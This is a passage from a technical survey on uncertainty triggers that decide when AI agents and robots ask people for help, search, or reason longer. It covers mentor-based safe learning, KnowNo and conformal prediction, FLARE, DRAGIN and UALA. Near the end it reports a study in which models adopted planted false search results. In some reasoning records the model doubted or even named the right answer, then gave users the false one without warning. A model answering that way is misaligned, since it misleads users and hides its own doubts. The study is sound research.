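YRC-Bench gives wider support to this explanation. In 15 of its 19 environments, oracles that used the raw observations did better than those that used only the novice's internal calculations.

### Guarantees when errors are irreversible

An agent that misses a coin can try again in the next level, but some errors can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't know which is which before choosing. An agent that learns only by trying therefore can't guarantee a good result. Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that every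 error is recoverable, or that the agent already knows enough to stay safe. Plaut and colleagues instead give the agent a *mentor*, who demonstrates the right action on request.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) had first studied safety alone, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, μ(x, a) is the probability that action a in situation x avoids a catastrophe at that step. The agent never observes this probability. The agent's chance of surviving T steps is the product of these probabilities, and its *regret* is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own.

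The agent also needs a way to apply advice from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where π(x) is the mentor's action in x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations, and L is a constant. If L is 0.1 and the situations are 0.2 apart, using the mentor's advice for one in the other changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.02.

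#### When rare questions are not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that safety can be impossible even with a mentor and local generalisation. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent whose questions become rare as T grows has a worst-case regret that approaches 1, which means that in the worst case the agent is almost certain not to survive even though the mentor is certain to.

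The proof divides the situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from advice about another. It has to guess in every section where it has not asked for advice. Local generalisation keeps the risk from each wrong guess small, but the risks add up.

For example, with 10,000 sections, a million steps and an L of 1, a wrong action adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions, each in a different section, still guesses in the other 9,000 and is wrong about half the time. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

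#### When both risk and questions can shrink

The outlook is better if the mentor's policy comes from a known family that is simple enough for an agent to learn in the ordinary setting, where errors are recoverable. (Formally, the family must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with situations that are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how hard a family is to learn.) The agent then combines two procedures:

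1. A standard learning algorithm predicts the mentor's action and occasionally asks a question at random to improve its predictions.
2. Before acting, the agent finds the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor advised the action it now proposes. If even that situation is too different, it asks.

The first procedure limits the number of errors, and the second limits the harm from each. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's regret and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero as T grows. The *total* extra risk shrinks even though the agent takes more steps, because the agent uses a stricter test of similarity when its task is longer.

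The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with irreversible errors and an unlimited number of states. Because the agent never observes the probabilities of catastrophe, its safety guarantee holds for every probability function that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues use this to show that the agent reaches states about as good as the mentor's and its average shortfall in reward per step approaches zero.

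An agent may become self-sufficient extremely slowly. The bound on the share of steps where it asks a question falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound reaches 10% after 10,000 steps if n is 1, but only after 10²² steps if n is 10. At a thousand steps per second, that would take over 300 billion years. The bound covers the worst case, and an agent that mostly encounters similar situations could need to ask far fewer questions.

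The guarantees are also relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be reckless too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor can be found who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. The mentor must also answer every question before the agent acts, and a remote operator supervising many driverless cars may not be able to do that.

The measure of similarity is probably the hardest condition to meet in practice. The agent must be able to tell how far the present situation is from earlier ones, though it does not need to know L or have a full description of each situation. In CoinRun, this could fail if the agent measured similarity with an internal representation that leaves out the coin. Two levels that differ only in the coin's position would look the same to it, even where the expert would act differently, so the agent would treat the new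 level as familiar and run past the coin without asking for help.

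## A household robot that asks when several actions look plausible

A household robot may need help even in a kitchen it knows well, because people give unclear instructions. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot told to put a bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The paper's system, KnowNo, has the robot ask which bowl the person means. Like the rules in YRC-Bench, KnowNo compares a confidence with a threshold, but it sets the threshold using a statistical method called *conformal prediction*, so that the robot chooses correctly at a rate the user has specified.

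At each decision, KnowNo follows four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and proposes four different actions. The software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct. The probability it gives to each letter is its confidence in that option.
3. The software keeps every option whose confidence reaches the threshold. These options are the *prediction set*.
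4. If the set contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot if the right option isn't in the set.

A long sentence is less probable than a short one even when both describe sensible actions. The multiple-choice format corrects for this by comparing the probabilities of option letters instead of whole sentences. In simulated tasks with vague quantities such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help 79% of the time when it used letter probabilities and 100% of the time when it used sentence probabilities.

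### From confidence to a threshold

Conformal prediction starts from calibration examples, which are tasks like those the robot will meet, each labelled with the right action. The score of example i is

sᵢ = 1 − (the model's confidence in the right action).

A high score means that the model gave the right action little confidence. With N examples and an accepted failure rate of ε, the software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

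k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is q̂, the prediction set contains every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q̂.

Suppose ten calibration examples have scores of 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.27, 0.36, 0.48, 0.65 and 0.90, and the user accepts a failure rate of 20%. Then k is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9. The ninth score is 0.65, so the threshold is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. Someone tells the robot to put the Coke in the drawer, and the kitchen has two drawers.

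| Option | Confidence | In the set? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the Coke in the top drawer | 0.54 | Yes |
| Put the Coke in the bottom drawer | 0.36 | Yes |
| Pick up the Coke | 0.05 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 | No |
| Pick up the Pepsi | 0.02 | No |

Two options reach the threshold, so the robot asks which drawer to open. If the formula used N instead of N + 1, k would be 8 and the threshold would be 0.52. The robot would then open the top drawer without asking.

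The extra 1 accounts for the new task. If the new task comes from the same source as the ten examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the ninth calibration score is therefore 9/11, or 82%. For the eighth score, the chance is 8/11, or 73%, which is below the 80% target.

This argument assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration tasks and the new task is equally likely. Tasks drawn independently from one fixed distribution meet this condition. The model's confidences don't have to be accurate, but inaccurate ones make the sets larger.

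### What the guarantee covers

The probability that the prediction set contains the right action is its *coverage*. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over new tasks and possible calibration sets, so a particular calibration set can give lower coverage than intended. With ten calibration examples and an accepted failure rate of 20%, there is a 38% chance that coverage on future tasks is below 80% and a 5% chance that it is below 60%.

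Ren and colleagues reduce this risk by using 400 examples and calibrating for a failure rate of about 11%, which makes them 99% sure that the actual rate stays within 15%. Labelling the examples took them about an hour and a half for tasks with one decision and four hours for longer tasks.

The average also hides differences between tasks. If 80% of a household's instructions are clear and 20% are ambiguous, a robot could meet an 80% target by getting every clear instruction right and every ambiguous one wrong.

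Many household tasks need several decisions. Each action changes what the robot faces next, so the decisions within a task are not exchangeable. A guarantee for each decision would also not be enough for the whole task. If each set had an independent 90% chance of containing the right action, all three sets in a three-step task would contain the right actions only 73% of the time.

Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one calibration example and use the model's lowest confidence in the right action at any step. If those confidences were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the task's score would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. They calculate the threshold as before and apply it at every step. If a task's lowest confidence reaches the threshold, the set contains the right action at every step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

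Every earlier action in the calibration tasks is assumed to be right, so they don't represent the situations a wrong action would lead to. But the robot has already failed the task at that point, so the failure rate doesn't change. The robot asks more questions on longer tasks, because the lowest of many confidences is usually lower than the lowest of a few, and this lowers the threshold.

The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that a wrong answer can cause a distribution shift, because the calibration tasks contain only correct decisions.

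### The original experiments

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with PaLM 2, a Google language model, on real robots. One robot arm sorted toy food by a person's tastes, which the instructions only partly revealed. Another robot fetched, stored and threw away objects in an office kitchen. They mainly compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reaches a fixed level. They set that level so that both rules would choose correct plans equally often in simulation.

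| Task and target | Rule | Correct plan | Task completed | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, 75% | Fixed total | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, 75% | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, 85% | Fixed total | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, 85% | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0 |

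KnowNo reduced the help rate by 14 percentage points in both settings, but its robots still often asked for help. The sorting robot asked at least once in 92% of its trials.

In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of its tasks even though 87% of its plans were correct. The guarantee applies to the choice of action, so the robot can still fail while carrying it out, for example by dropping the bowl. The guarantee assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out whatever action it chooses.

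The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone. The kitchen robot acted without help in 33% of tasks, and its plan was wrong in 13% of all tasks. If all the wrong plans came when it acted alone, it was wrong in 39% of those tasks. Errors made without help are the most worrying, because a person who is asked can at least stop the robot.

Ren and colleagues also tried replacing PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E over A and B, whatever they stood for. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%.

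### Meeting the target by always asking

A robot can meet any coverage target by including every option in every set and leaving the decision to a person. With too few calibration examples, the procedure requires this. For the ten examples above and an accepted failure rate of 5%, k is 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, rounded up to 11. There is no eleventh score, so every set must contain every option and the robot must always ask. At this failure rate, the procedure needs at least 19 examples before it can exclude any option.

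More data does not help if the model is confidently wrong. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) applied conformal prediction to Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, in a simulated grid world with six possible actions. Before any training for the task, the model gave high confidence to a wrong action at every decision. The threshold therefore fell so low that every prediction set contained all six actions. Coverage was 100%, above the 95% target, but the help rate was also 100%, so reporting only the coverage would make the robot look much better than it was.

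Even together, the two figures can mislead, because a robot may ask about the wrong things. For *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions that differ in one detail, such as pouring coffee into "a ceramic mug" or "a mug" when there are several mugs. They tested KnowNo and other methods on language models that are now several generations old. With most methods, the models asked almost always or almost never, whether or not the instruction was clear.

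KnowNo produced a larger set for the ambiguous instruction in only 16% of pairs with GPT-4, 27% with GPT-3.5 and 40% with Llama-3-8B. Ivanova and colleagues expect a robot with good judgement to resolve 58% of ambiguous instructions by common sense, without asking. But the sets also had the wrong contents. Where the robot should have asked which object the person meant, the overlap between its set and the real alternatives averaged below 20% for every method. When Ivanova and colleagues repeated the kitchen test on KnowNo's own tasks, they got results similar to the original, with 79% success and a help rate of 80%. This suggests that the poor results come from harder instructions and not from a faulty copy of the method.

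Asking the model to reason first has had mixed effects. *Introspective Planning* (2024) reports that better reasoning about ambiguity before calibration led to far fewer questions about clear instructions than KnowNo asked at the same target. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) found that ordinary step-by-step reasoning led a model to treat almost everything as ambiguous and ask for help nearly 100% of the time. Results improved when the model listed what the user might want, estimated the probability of each possibility, and scored the robot's options under each one.

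### CoFineLLM: training a model to ask less

Conformal prediction normally begins after training has finished. CoFineLLM also uses it during training, so that the finished model produces smaller sets. The training loss is the usual penalty for giving the right action a low probability, plus a weight λ times a second penalty. If the right action is in the set, the second penalty is

max(0, p_rival − threshold),

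where p_rival is the highest confidence given to any wrong action. If the right action is not in the set, the second penalty is zero.

In the drawer example, if the top drawer is right, the rival action's confidence of 0.36 is above the threshold of 0.35, so the penalty is 0.36 − 0.35 = 0.01. Training would lower the rival's confidence below the threshold, and the robot would stop asking. If the right action itself were below the threshold, a smaller set would not help, so training would only raise that action's probability. The software recalculates the threshold regularly because the confidences change as the model learns.

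This method regularises the model during training, which makes the trigger fire less often at run time. Wang and colleagues trained the model on 4,000 missions in the grid world, such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key, and tested it on 400 others at a target coverage of 95%.

| Model | Coverage | Help rate | Missions completed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100% | 100% | 0% |
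| Ordinary training | 98.7% | 12.7% | 41.2% |
| CoFineLLM | 98.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% |

Most of the fall in the help rate came from ordinary training, which made the model good at the task. The conformal penalty removed about a quarter of the remaining questions at the same coverage. Its effect varied with the coverage target, reducing the help rate from 3.7% to 1.0% at 85% coverage but only from 14.4% to 13.3% at 96%.

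Coverage was well above the target in all these tests, reaching 97% when the target was 85%. Calibration on 400 missions should bring it close to 85%. But a mission can probably succeed through actions other than the one labelled as right. If so, the robot would still ask more often than its user's target requires.

Engineers can also reduce the number of questions by changing the score without changing the model. KnowNo is designed to keep the average set small, but a smaller average doesn't always mean fewer questions. Two sets with one and three options have the same average size as two sets with two options each, but the robot asks once in the first case and twice in the second. In *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025) propose a score designed specifically to produce sets with one option. In tests on images and multiple-choice questions, it raised the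 frequency of such sets by more than 20% in some cases, with little effect on average size. They did not test it on robots.

### When use differs from calibration

If a robot moves to a new home where people phrase their requests differently, its tasks are no longer exchangeable with the calibration tasks, and coverage can fall to any level. The threshold stays fixed, so the robot may make more mistakes without asking more questions.

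Researchers sometimes argue for exchangeability instead of testing it. *CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to decide what household robots should tell each other. It gives seven reasons for treating calibration and test cases as independent draws from one distribution, including that the language model's understanding stays the same from scene to scene.

The model's confidences can change even when its understanding and the tasks do not. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied two settings that operators often change after calibration: numerical precision, which is reduced to save memory, and temperature, which makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme. They tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions with a target coverage of 90%. Average coverage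 was 90.2% when the settings matched those used in calibration, but fell to 63.9% when they differed, and to 50.8% in the worst case.

Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the drawer example, this raises the top drawer's confidence from 0.54 to 0.69 and lowers the bottom drawer's from 0.36 to 0.30. Only the top drawer now reaches the 0.35 threshold, so the robot stops asking, although neither the kitchen nor the instruction has changed.

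One remedy is to calibrate for every combination of settings and use the lowest confidence threshold. This keeps the coverage guarantee for each combination but generally makes the sets larger, so a robot would ask more often.

Wang and colleagues tested CoFineLLM under a different kind of shift by moving it to a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, while keeping the old threshold. Coverage was 98.1%, and the help rate was 6%, compared with 11.7% for the model with ordinary training. This is encouraging, but the new grid may have been easier. It had 15 cells instead of 36, and both models completed more missions without help than in the original world.

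Another approach is to adjust the threshold as the robot works. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes that such methods can handle data that are not exchangeable, but they guarantee coverage only over the long run, not at each step. This is a serious drawback if a single mistake could start a fire.

### Recalibrating after the robot learns

A robot that learns from the answers it receives also causes a shift, because learning changes its confidences. Yuan and colleagues built a successor to KnowNo that recalibrates after learning. The robot samples ten possible movements and predicts their outcomes, and a language model compares descriptions of those outcomes with the instruction. The robot asks a question if several outcomes seem plausible. If none does, it asks a person to guide the arm and learns from the correction. In two tasks with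 a real arm, people had to step in on 6% and 5% of steps, compared with 16% and 26% for a method triggered by disagreement among several models.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrate on completed tasks, so their guarantee also covers failures of movement. Their simulated robot arm uses a memory of expert demonstrations, and a separate network predicts how far the arm's next action will be from the expert's. The robot asks when the predicted distance exceeds a threshold.

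To choose the threshold, Liu and colleagues run the calibration tasks with every candidate and count the failures. They accept a candidate only if it fails so few times that this result would be very unlikely if its true failure rate were the maximum allowed. Among the accepted candidates, they choose the one that makes the robot ask least often. For example, suppose there are ten candidates, 100 tasks, a maximum failure rate of 20%, and an allowed risk of 10% of accepting any candidate that exceeds that rate. A candidate would then pass with at most 10 failures.

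They also compared their method with asking at random, which in CoinRun had beaten triggers based on uncertainty. The table gives averages over four groups of tasks.

| Rule for asking | Success | Help rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 62.8% | 0 |
| Ask at random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| Entropy of the robot's actions | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| Predicted difference from the expert | 72.0% | 49.0% |

At the same help rate, the trained trigger raised success by 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 points for random asking. The trigger probably did well because it had learned from the expert's actions. But the targets were modest. On long tasks, the robot asked at 66.3% of decisions and succeeded 42.7% of the time, meeting its 40% target.

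When Liu and colleagues added the expert's corrections to the robot's memory, success rose and the help rate fell over successive rounds. The best threshold also changed, so they recalibrated on fresh tasks after every round. Recalibration is quick in simulation, but in a real kitchen, testing ten candidate thresholds on 100 tasks each would require 1,000 runs after every update, with an expert available throughout.

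## Language models that search or reason longer when unsure

A household robot that can't tell which bowl to use has to ask someone, but a language model that is unsure of a factual answer can often search for it or reason for longer. Both take time and computation, and an irrelevant or false search result may turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A good trigger could therefore improve accuracy as well as save time and computation.

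### FLARE: checking each sentence before keeping it

An early system of this kind was FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*. It works through an answer one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without searching.
2. The software checks the probability that the model gave to each token in the draft.
3. If every probability reaches a threshold, the sentence stays.
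4. Otherwise, the software searches, and the model rewrites the sentence with the retrieved passages in view.

Suppose someone asks when Tower Bridge in London opened, and the threshold is 0.5. The model drafts a sentence with these made-up probabilities:

| Tower | Bridge | opened | in | 1886 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.41 |

The date's probability falls below the threshold, so FLARE searches. Searching for the whole draft might return pages about 1886, the year construction began. FLARE therefore deletes the doubtful tokens and searches for "Tower Bridge opened in", or has a language model write a question that the doubtful words would answer. Once FLARE finds a passage with the opening date, the model can rewrite the sentence with 1894.

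Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with GPT-3.5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water.

| When the model searches | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.2 | 72.9 |
| Once, at the start | 39.4 | 68.6 |
| Every sentence, using the previous sentence as the query | 39.0 | 71.0 |
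| When a draft contains a doubtful token (FLARE) | 51.0 | 77.3 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, most of FLARE's gain came from its choice of query. A version that searched for every sentence, using the full draft as its query, scored 48.8%. Accuracy stopped rising once FLARE searched for about 60% of sentences, so the trigger mainly saved searches on this dataset. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell when FLARE searched for more than half of the sentences, so the trigger also protected accuracy.

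### DRAGIN: deciding what to search for

FLARE treats every token alike. A model that knows the date may still hesitate between "opened" and "was completed", and FLARE would then run a pointless search. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, score each token by

entropy × attention × s.

Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about which token to write. Attention measures how strongly the model uses one token when processing another, and the score takes the highest attention from any later token to this one. The last factor, s, is 0 for common words such as "the" and 1 for all others. A date with an entropy of 1.5 and an attention of 0.6 scores 1.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.9, which would trigger a search if the threshold were 0.6.

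DRAGIN also builds its query from the words, anywhere in the preceding text, that the uncertain token attended to most. If the draft were "It opened in 1886", FLARE's query would be "It opened in", which does not name the bridge. DRAGIN's query could include "Tower Bridge" from an earlier sentence.

DRAGIN with Llama 2 13B, a 2023 Meta model, answered 31.4% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, another question set that requires combining facts from several articles. It averaged 3.5 searches per question, while searching for every sentence averaged 4.6 and scored 26.7%. FLARE scored 18.0%, lower than the model's 22.3% without any searches.

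Su and colleagues also tested the timing and the query separately. DRAGIN's timing scored higher than searching for every sentence with the same kind of query, by 1.6 points with Llama 2 and 9.3 points with another model, Vicuna. When the timing was the same, DRAGIN's queries outscored FLARE's by 5.2 and 6.3 points. DRAGIN needs access to the model's attention, which many commercial services do not provide.

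### UALA: using tools when sampled answers disagree

Disagreement between sampled answers can be measured from text alone. In *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent*, Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2024) use it to decide when an agent may use its tools. Their system, UALA, takes the model's main answer and samples nine more. Its uncertainty is the share of the nine that differ from the main answer, so if three differ, the uncertainty is 0.33. If the uncertainty exceeds the average for calibration questions that the model answered correctly, the agent searches Wikipedia or Google. Another version of UALA uses token probabilities instead.

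The table gives results for ChatGPT on 500 HotpotQA questions. ReAct is a standard agent design that uses tools on every question.

| Method | Correct answers | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no tools | 34.8% | 0 |
| Majority vote over nine samples, no tools | 39.4% | 0 |
| ReAct | 32.0% | 2,114 |
| UALA, token probabilities | 38.2% | 403 |
| UALA, sampled disagreement | 39.8% | 1,183 |

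UALA easily beat ReAct, but when UALA measures uncertainty by disagreement among samples, majority voting is the fairer comparison because it needs about as many samples. UALA made 1,183 tool calls and scored only 0.4 points higher than the vote, a difference of two questions. Some runs that used tools ended without an answer, and when UALA fell back on the model's own answer in those cases, its score rose to 41.3%.

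### Comparisons with always searching

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 questions from each of six collections. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of these methods, with the average number of searches per question in brackets. The sampling trigger measures how similarly several answers are worded. AdaptiveRAG is a learned policy in which a classifier takes the question and selects no search, one search or several.

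| Policy | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6 (0) | 63.6 (0) | 31.8 (0) |
| Always search once | 49.6 (1.00) | 61.0 (1.00) | 37.4 (1.00) |
| Search at every reasoning step | 47.8 (2.70) | 60.8 (2.74) | 45.4 (4.38) |
| Sampling trigger | 51.2 (0.58) | 64.6 (0.22) | 37.6 (0.97) |
| FLARE | 45.0 (2.07) | 64.8 (1.39) | 42.4 (2.85) |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 (2.24) | 66.6 (2.06) | 45.6 (2.92) |
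| AdaptiveRAG | 49.6 (0.98) | 62.8 (0.54) | 45.4 (2.64) |

On the simpler questions in the first two columns, the sampling trigger did better than always searching and used far fewer searches. But its lead on Natural Questions is only eight questions out of 500, and the search counts leave out the computation used for sampling. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it searched almost every time and gained nothing, because one search is seldom enough there. DRAGIN and AdaptiveRAG matched the accuracy of searching at every step with at least a third fewer searches.

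DRAGIN's accuracy probably owes more to repeated searches with good queries than to its trigger detecting gaps in the model's knowledge. Moskvoretskii and colleagues directly tested how well DRAGIN detects those gaps, and it did poorly.

#### How much a trigger could gain

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, work out the most that any trigger could add. Searching *rescues* some answers that would have been wrong and *harms* others that would have been right. A perfect trigger would get every rescue and avoid every harm, so its accuracy would be

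accuracy without search + rescue rate = accuracy with search + harm rate.

Its lead over the better of the two fixed policies is therefore the smaller of the two rates.

They measured both rates for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on TriviaQA. When the model read five passages from a large Wikipedia index, searching rescued 14.7% of answers and harmed 13.2%, so a perfect trigger could have gained 13.2 points. A trigger based on token probabilities gained 5.1 points over the best fixed policy with the same limit of two passages per question on average. When each question came with a small pool of passages that usually contained the answer, the harm rate was 3.7%. The trigger then gained 1.1 points and did worse than reading two or three passages every time.

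This changed when the system was limited to an average of half a passage per question. The trigger then did better in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points, because it gave the passages to the questions that needed them most.

The trigger reduces the number of passages the model reads, but it doesn't always save time, because the model has to draft an answer before the trigger can evaluate it. In the Wikipedia test, drafting took about 107 milliseconds, while searching and answering with one passage took 132. The trigger would have to skip more than 81% of searches to be faster than always reading one passage.

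#### Newer models and learned policies

Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, ran a similar comparison with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model drafted an answer and stated its confidence, and the software searched if the confidence was below a threshold. Answers were scored from 0 to 100 for word overlap with the reference answer. The average score was 40.1 with no searching, 46.7 when the software always searched and 48.3 when it used the threshold. With the threshold, it searched for about 79% of questions, but the drafts raised the total text processed by 28%.

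The trigger probably contributed less to the gains than the averages suggest. With the trigger, GPT-5.5 searched for 98.5% of questions and still scored 1.6 points higher than when it always searched, the same as the average gain for all three models. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it searched for every question and gained 1.5 points. Skipped searches can't explain those gains, so they must come from differences in prompts or random variation between runs. The evidence for the trigger is better on TriviaQA, where searching slightly lowered the scores of Gemini and Claude. With the trigger, Gemini searched for 19% of questions and Claude for 32%, and both beat their scores under either fixed policy.

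Developers can also train an agent to decide when to search. *SAAS* (2026) compares an agent's success on each question with and without search, then penalises searches it did not need. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the opposite problem of stopping before the agent has enough evidence. By the end of training, its agent made over six different queries per question on average, more than agents trained with two earlier methods.

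### Reasoning longer at uncertain points

Searching helps little when the model has the facts but has not worked out what follows from them. In that case, uncertainty can trigger extra reasoning instead. Zhang and colleagues describe two such methods in their survey of uncertainty as a control signal.

When generating code, UnCert-CoT measures the model's uncertainty at the start of each new line, after any indentation. It uses either the entropy of the next token or the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens. If the model is too uncertain, it reasons step by step before writing the code. Otherwise it writes the code directly. For example, if the model gives "return" a probability of 0.95, the gap is at least 0.90 and it writes the code directly. If it gives "for" 0.46 and "while" 0.44, the gap is 0.02 and it reasons first. Both kinds of loop might work equally well, so this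 trigger, like FLARE's, can fire when the model is unsure only about wording.

Momentum uncertainty reasoning (MUR) combines the uncertainty of successive steps instead of judging each step alone, then adds reasoning to the parts of a solution that seem to need it. Zhang and colleagues report that MUR cuts computation by over 50% while improving accuracy. They consider a single threshold simpler but sensitive to its setting, and a poor setting can make a model reason too much or too little.

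The confidence scores used for such decisions should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but they don't have to be well calibrated. A model that is 70% confident in every answer, and right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help it choose between two lines of reasoning. The same holds for search triggers with tuned thresholds. When Dong, Qin and Shah recalibrated their confidence scores, none of the decisions to search changed, because the scores stayed in the same order. Calibration does matter for a value-of-information rule, because the rule uses the probabilities themselves and not just their order.

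### Errors the model is sure of

If the model had given 1886 a probability of 0.95, FLARE would have kept the wrong date. Extra reasoning would not have started either.

Sah and colleagues set Gemini's threshold at 100%, so the software skipped a search only when Gemini reported 100% confidence. On Natural Questions, this happened for 55% of the questions, and the trigger scored 36.8, compared with 41.5 for always searching. The threshold could not be set any higher. Across all six collections, Gemini's average confidence was 87.5%, but only 37.5% of its answers without search exactly matched the reference. Exact matching rejects some correct answers, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

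Token probabilities are also an imperfect guide to when a search will help. Dong, Qin and Shah studied questions where reading one passage changed whether the model's answer was right. They tested whether the model had initially been less confident in the answers that the passage corrected than in those it made wrong. The AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. Developers could estimate how many errors the trigger misses by also running searches for a random sample of confident answers.

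### Search results that mislead

A search can make a model more certain without making it more accurate. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 1886 and 1894 as an opening date, so its entropy is 1 bit. It then reads a page that wrongly gives 1886, and its probability for that year rises to 97%. Its entropy falls to 0.19 bits, so a trigger that checked entropy again would not start another search.

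In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They measured the model's average stated confidence on only the questions it got wrong in all three of their settings.

| Setting | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 87.9% | 85.9% |
| Search, through prompting | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Search, after training to use it | 94.8% | 96.7% |

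The answers were wrong every time, but the model was more confident after searching. On mathematics problems, running code instead lowered the model's confidence in wrong answers, possibly because a program that fails is clear evidence of a mistake. Search does not always inflate confidence. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, cites an experiment in which search improved calibration on general questions.

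Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, replaced the right answer in real search results with a plausible false one and gave the results to 14 models. On average, the models repeated the false answer 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. Without search results, all 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, when given altered results. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 gave up between 33% and 40% of their correct answers.

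Yang and colleagues measured the models' answers, not their certainty, so the experiment does not show that uncertainty fell. But it does show that a second check based on the final answer may come too late. UALA's second check passes a question to a person if the agent is still unsure after searching, so an agent that has confidently adopted a false result would not trigger it.

Instructing the models to verify what their tools returned made them repeat fewer false answers, with little loss of accuracy when the results were correct. A trigger may also work better if it acts before the final answer. In some of the available reasoning records, the model questioned the false result or even stated the right answer, then gave the user the false one without a warning. Software could compare the model's draft with the search result and consult another source when the two conflict, however confident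 the final answer is.

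## Choosing between asking the user and checking the facts

An agent that handles bookings or orders can ask its user questions or look up facts, so when it is unsure, it has to work out which source has the missing information. For example, only the traveller knows which flight they prefer, but the airline's records show whether the ticket allows changes. Asking the traveller about fare rules wastes their time, and searching the records won't reveal a preference the traveller hasn't stated.

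In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use mutual information to choose between asking the user and checking the facts. They built their system, PROUR (proactive uncertainty routing), for τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a hidden goal. The agent talks to the customer and uses the company's database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state and the customer has received the required information.

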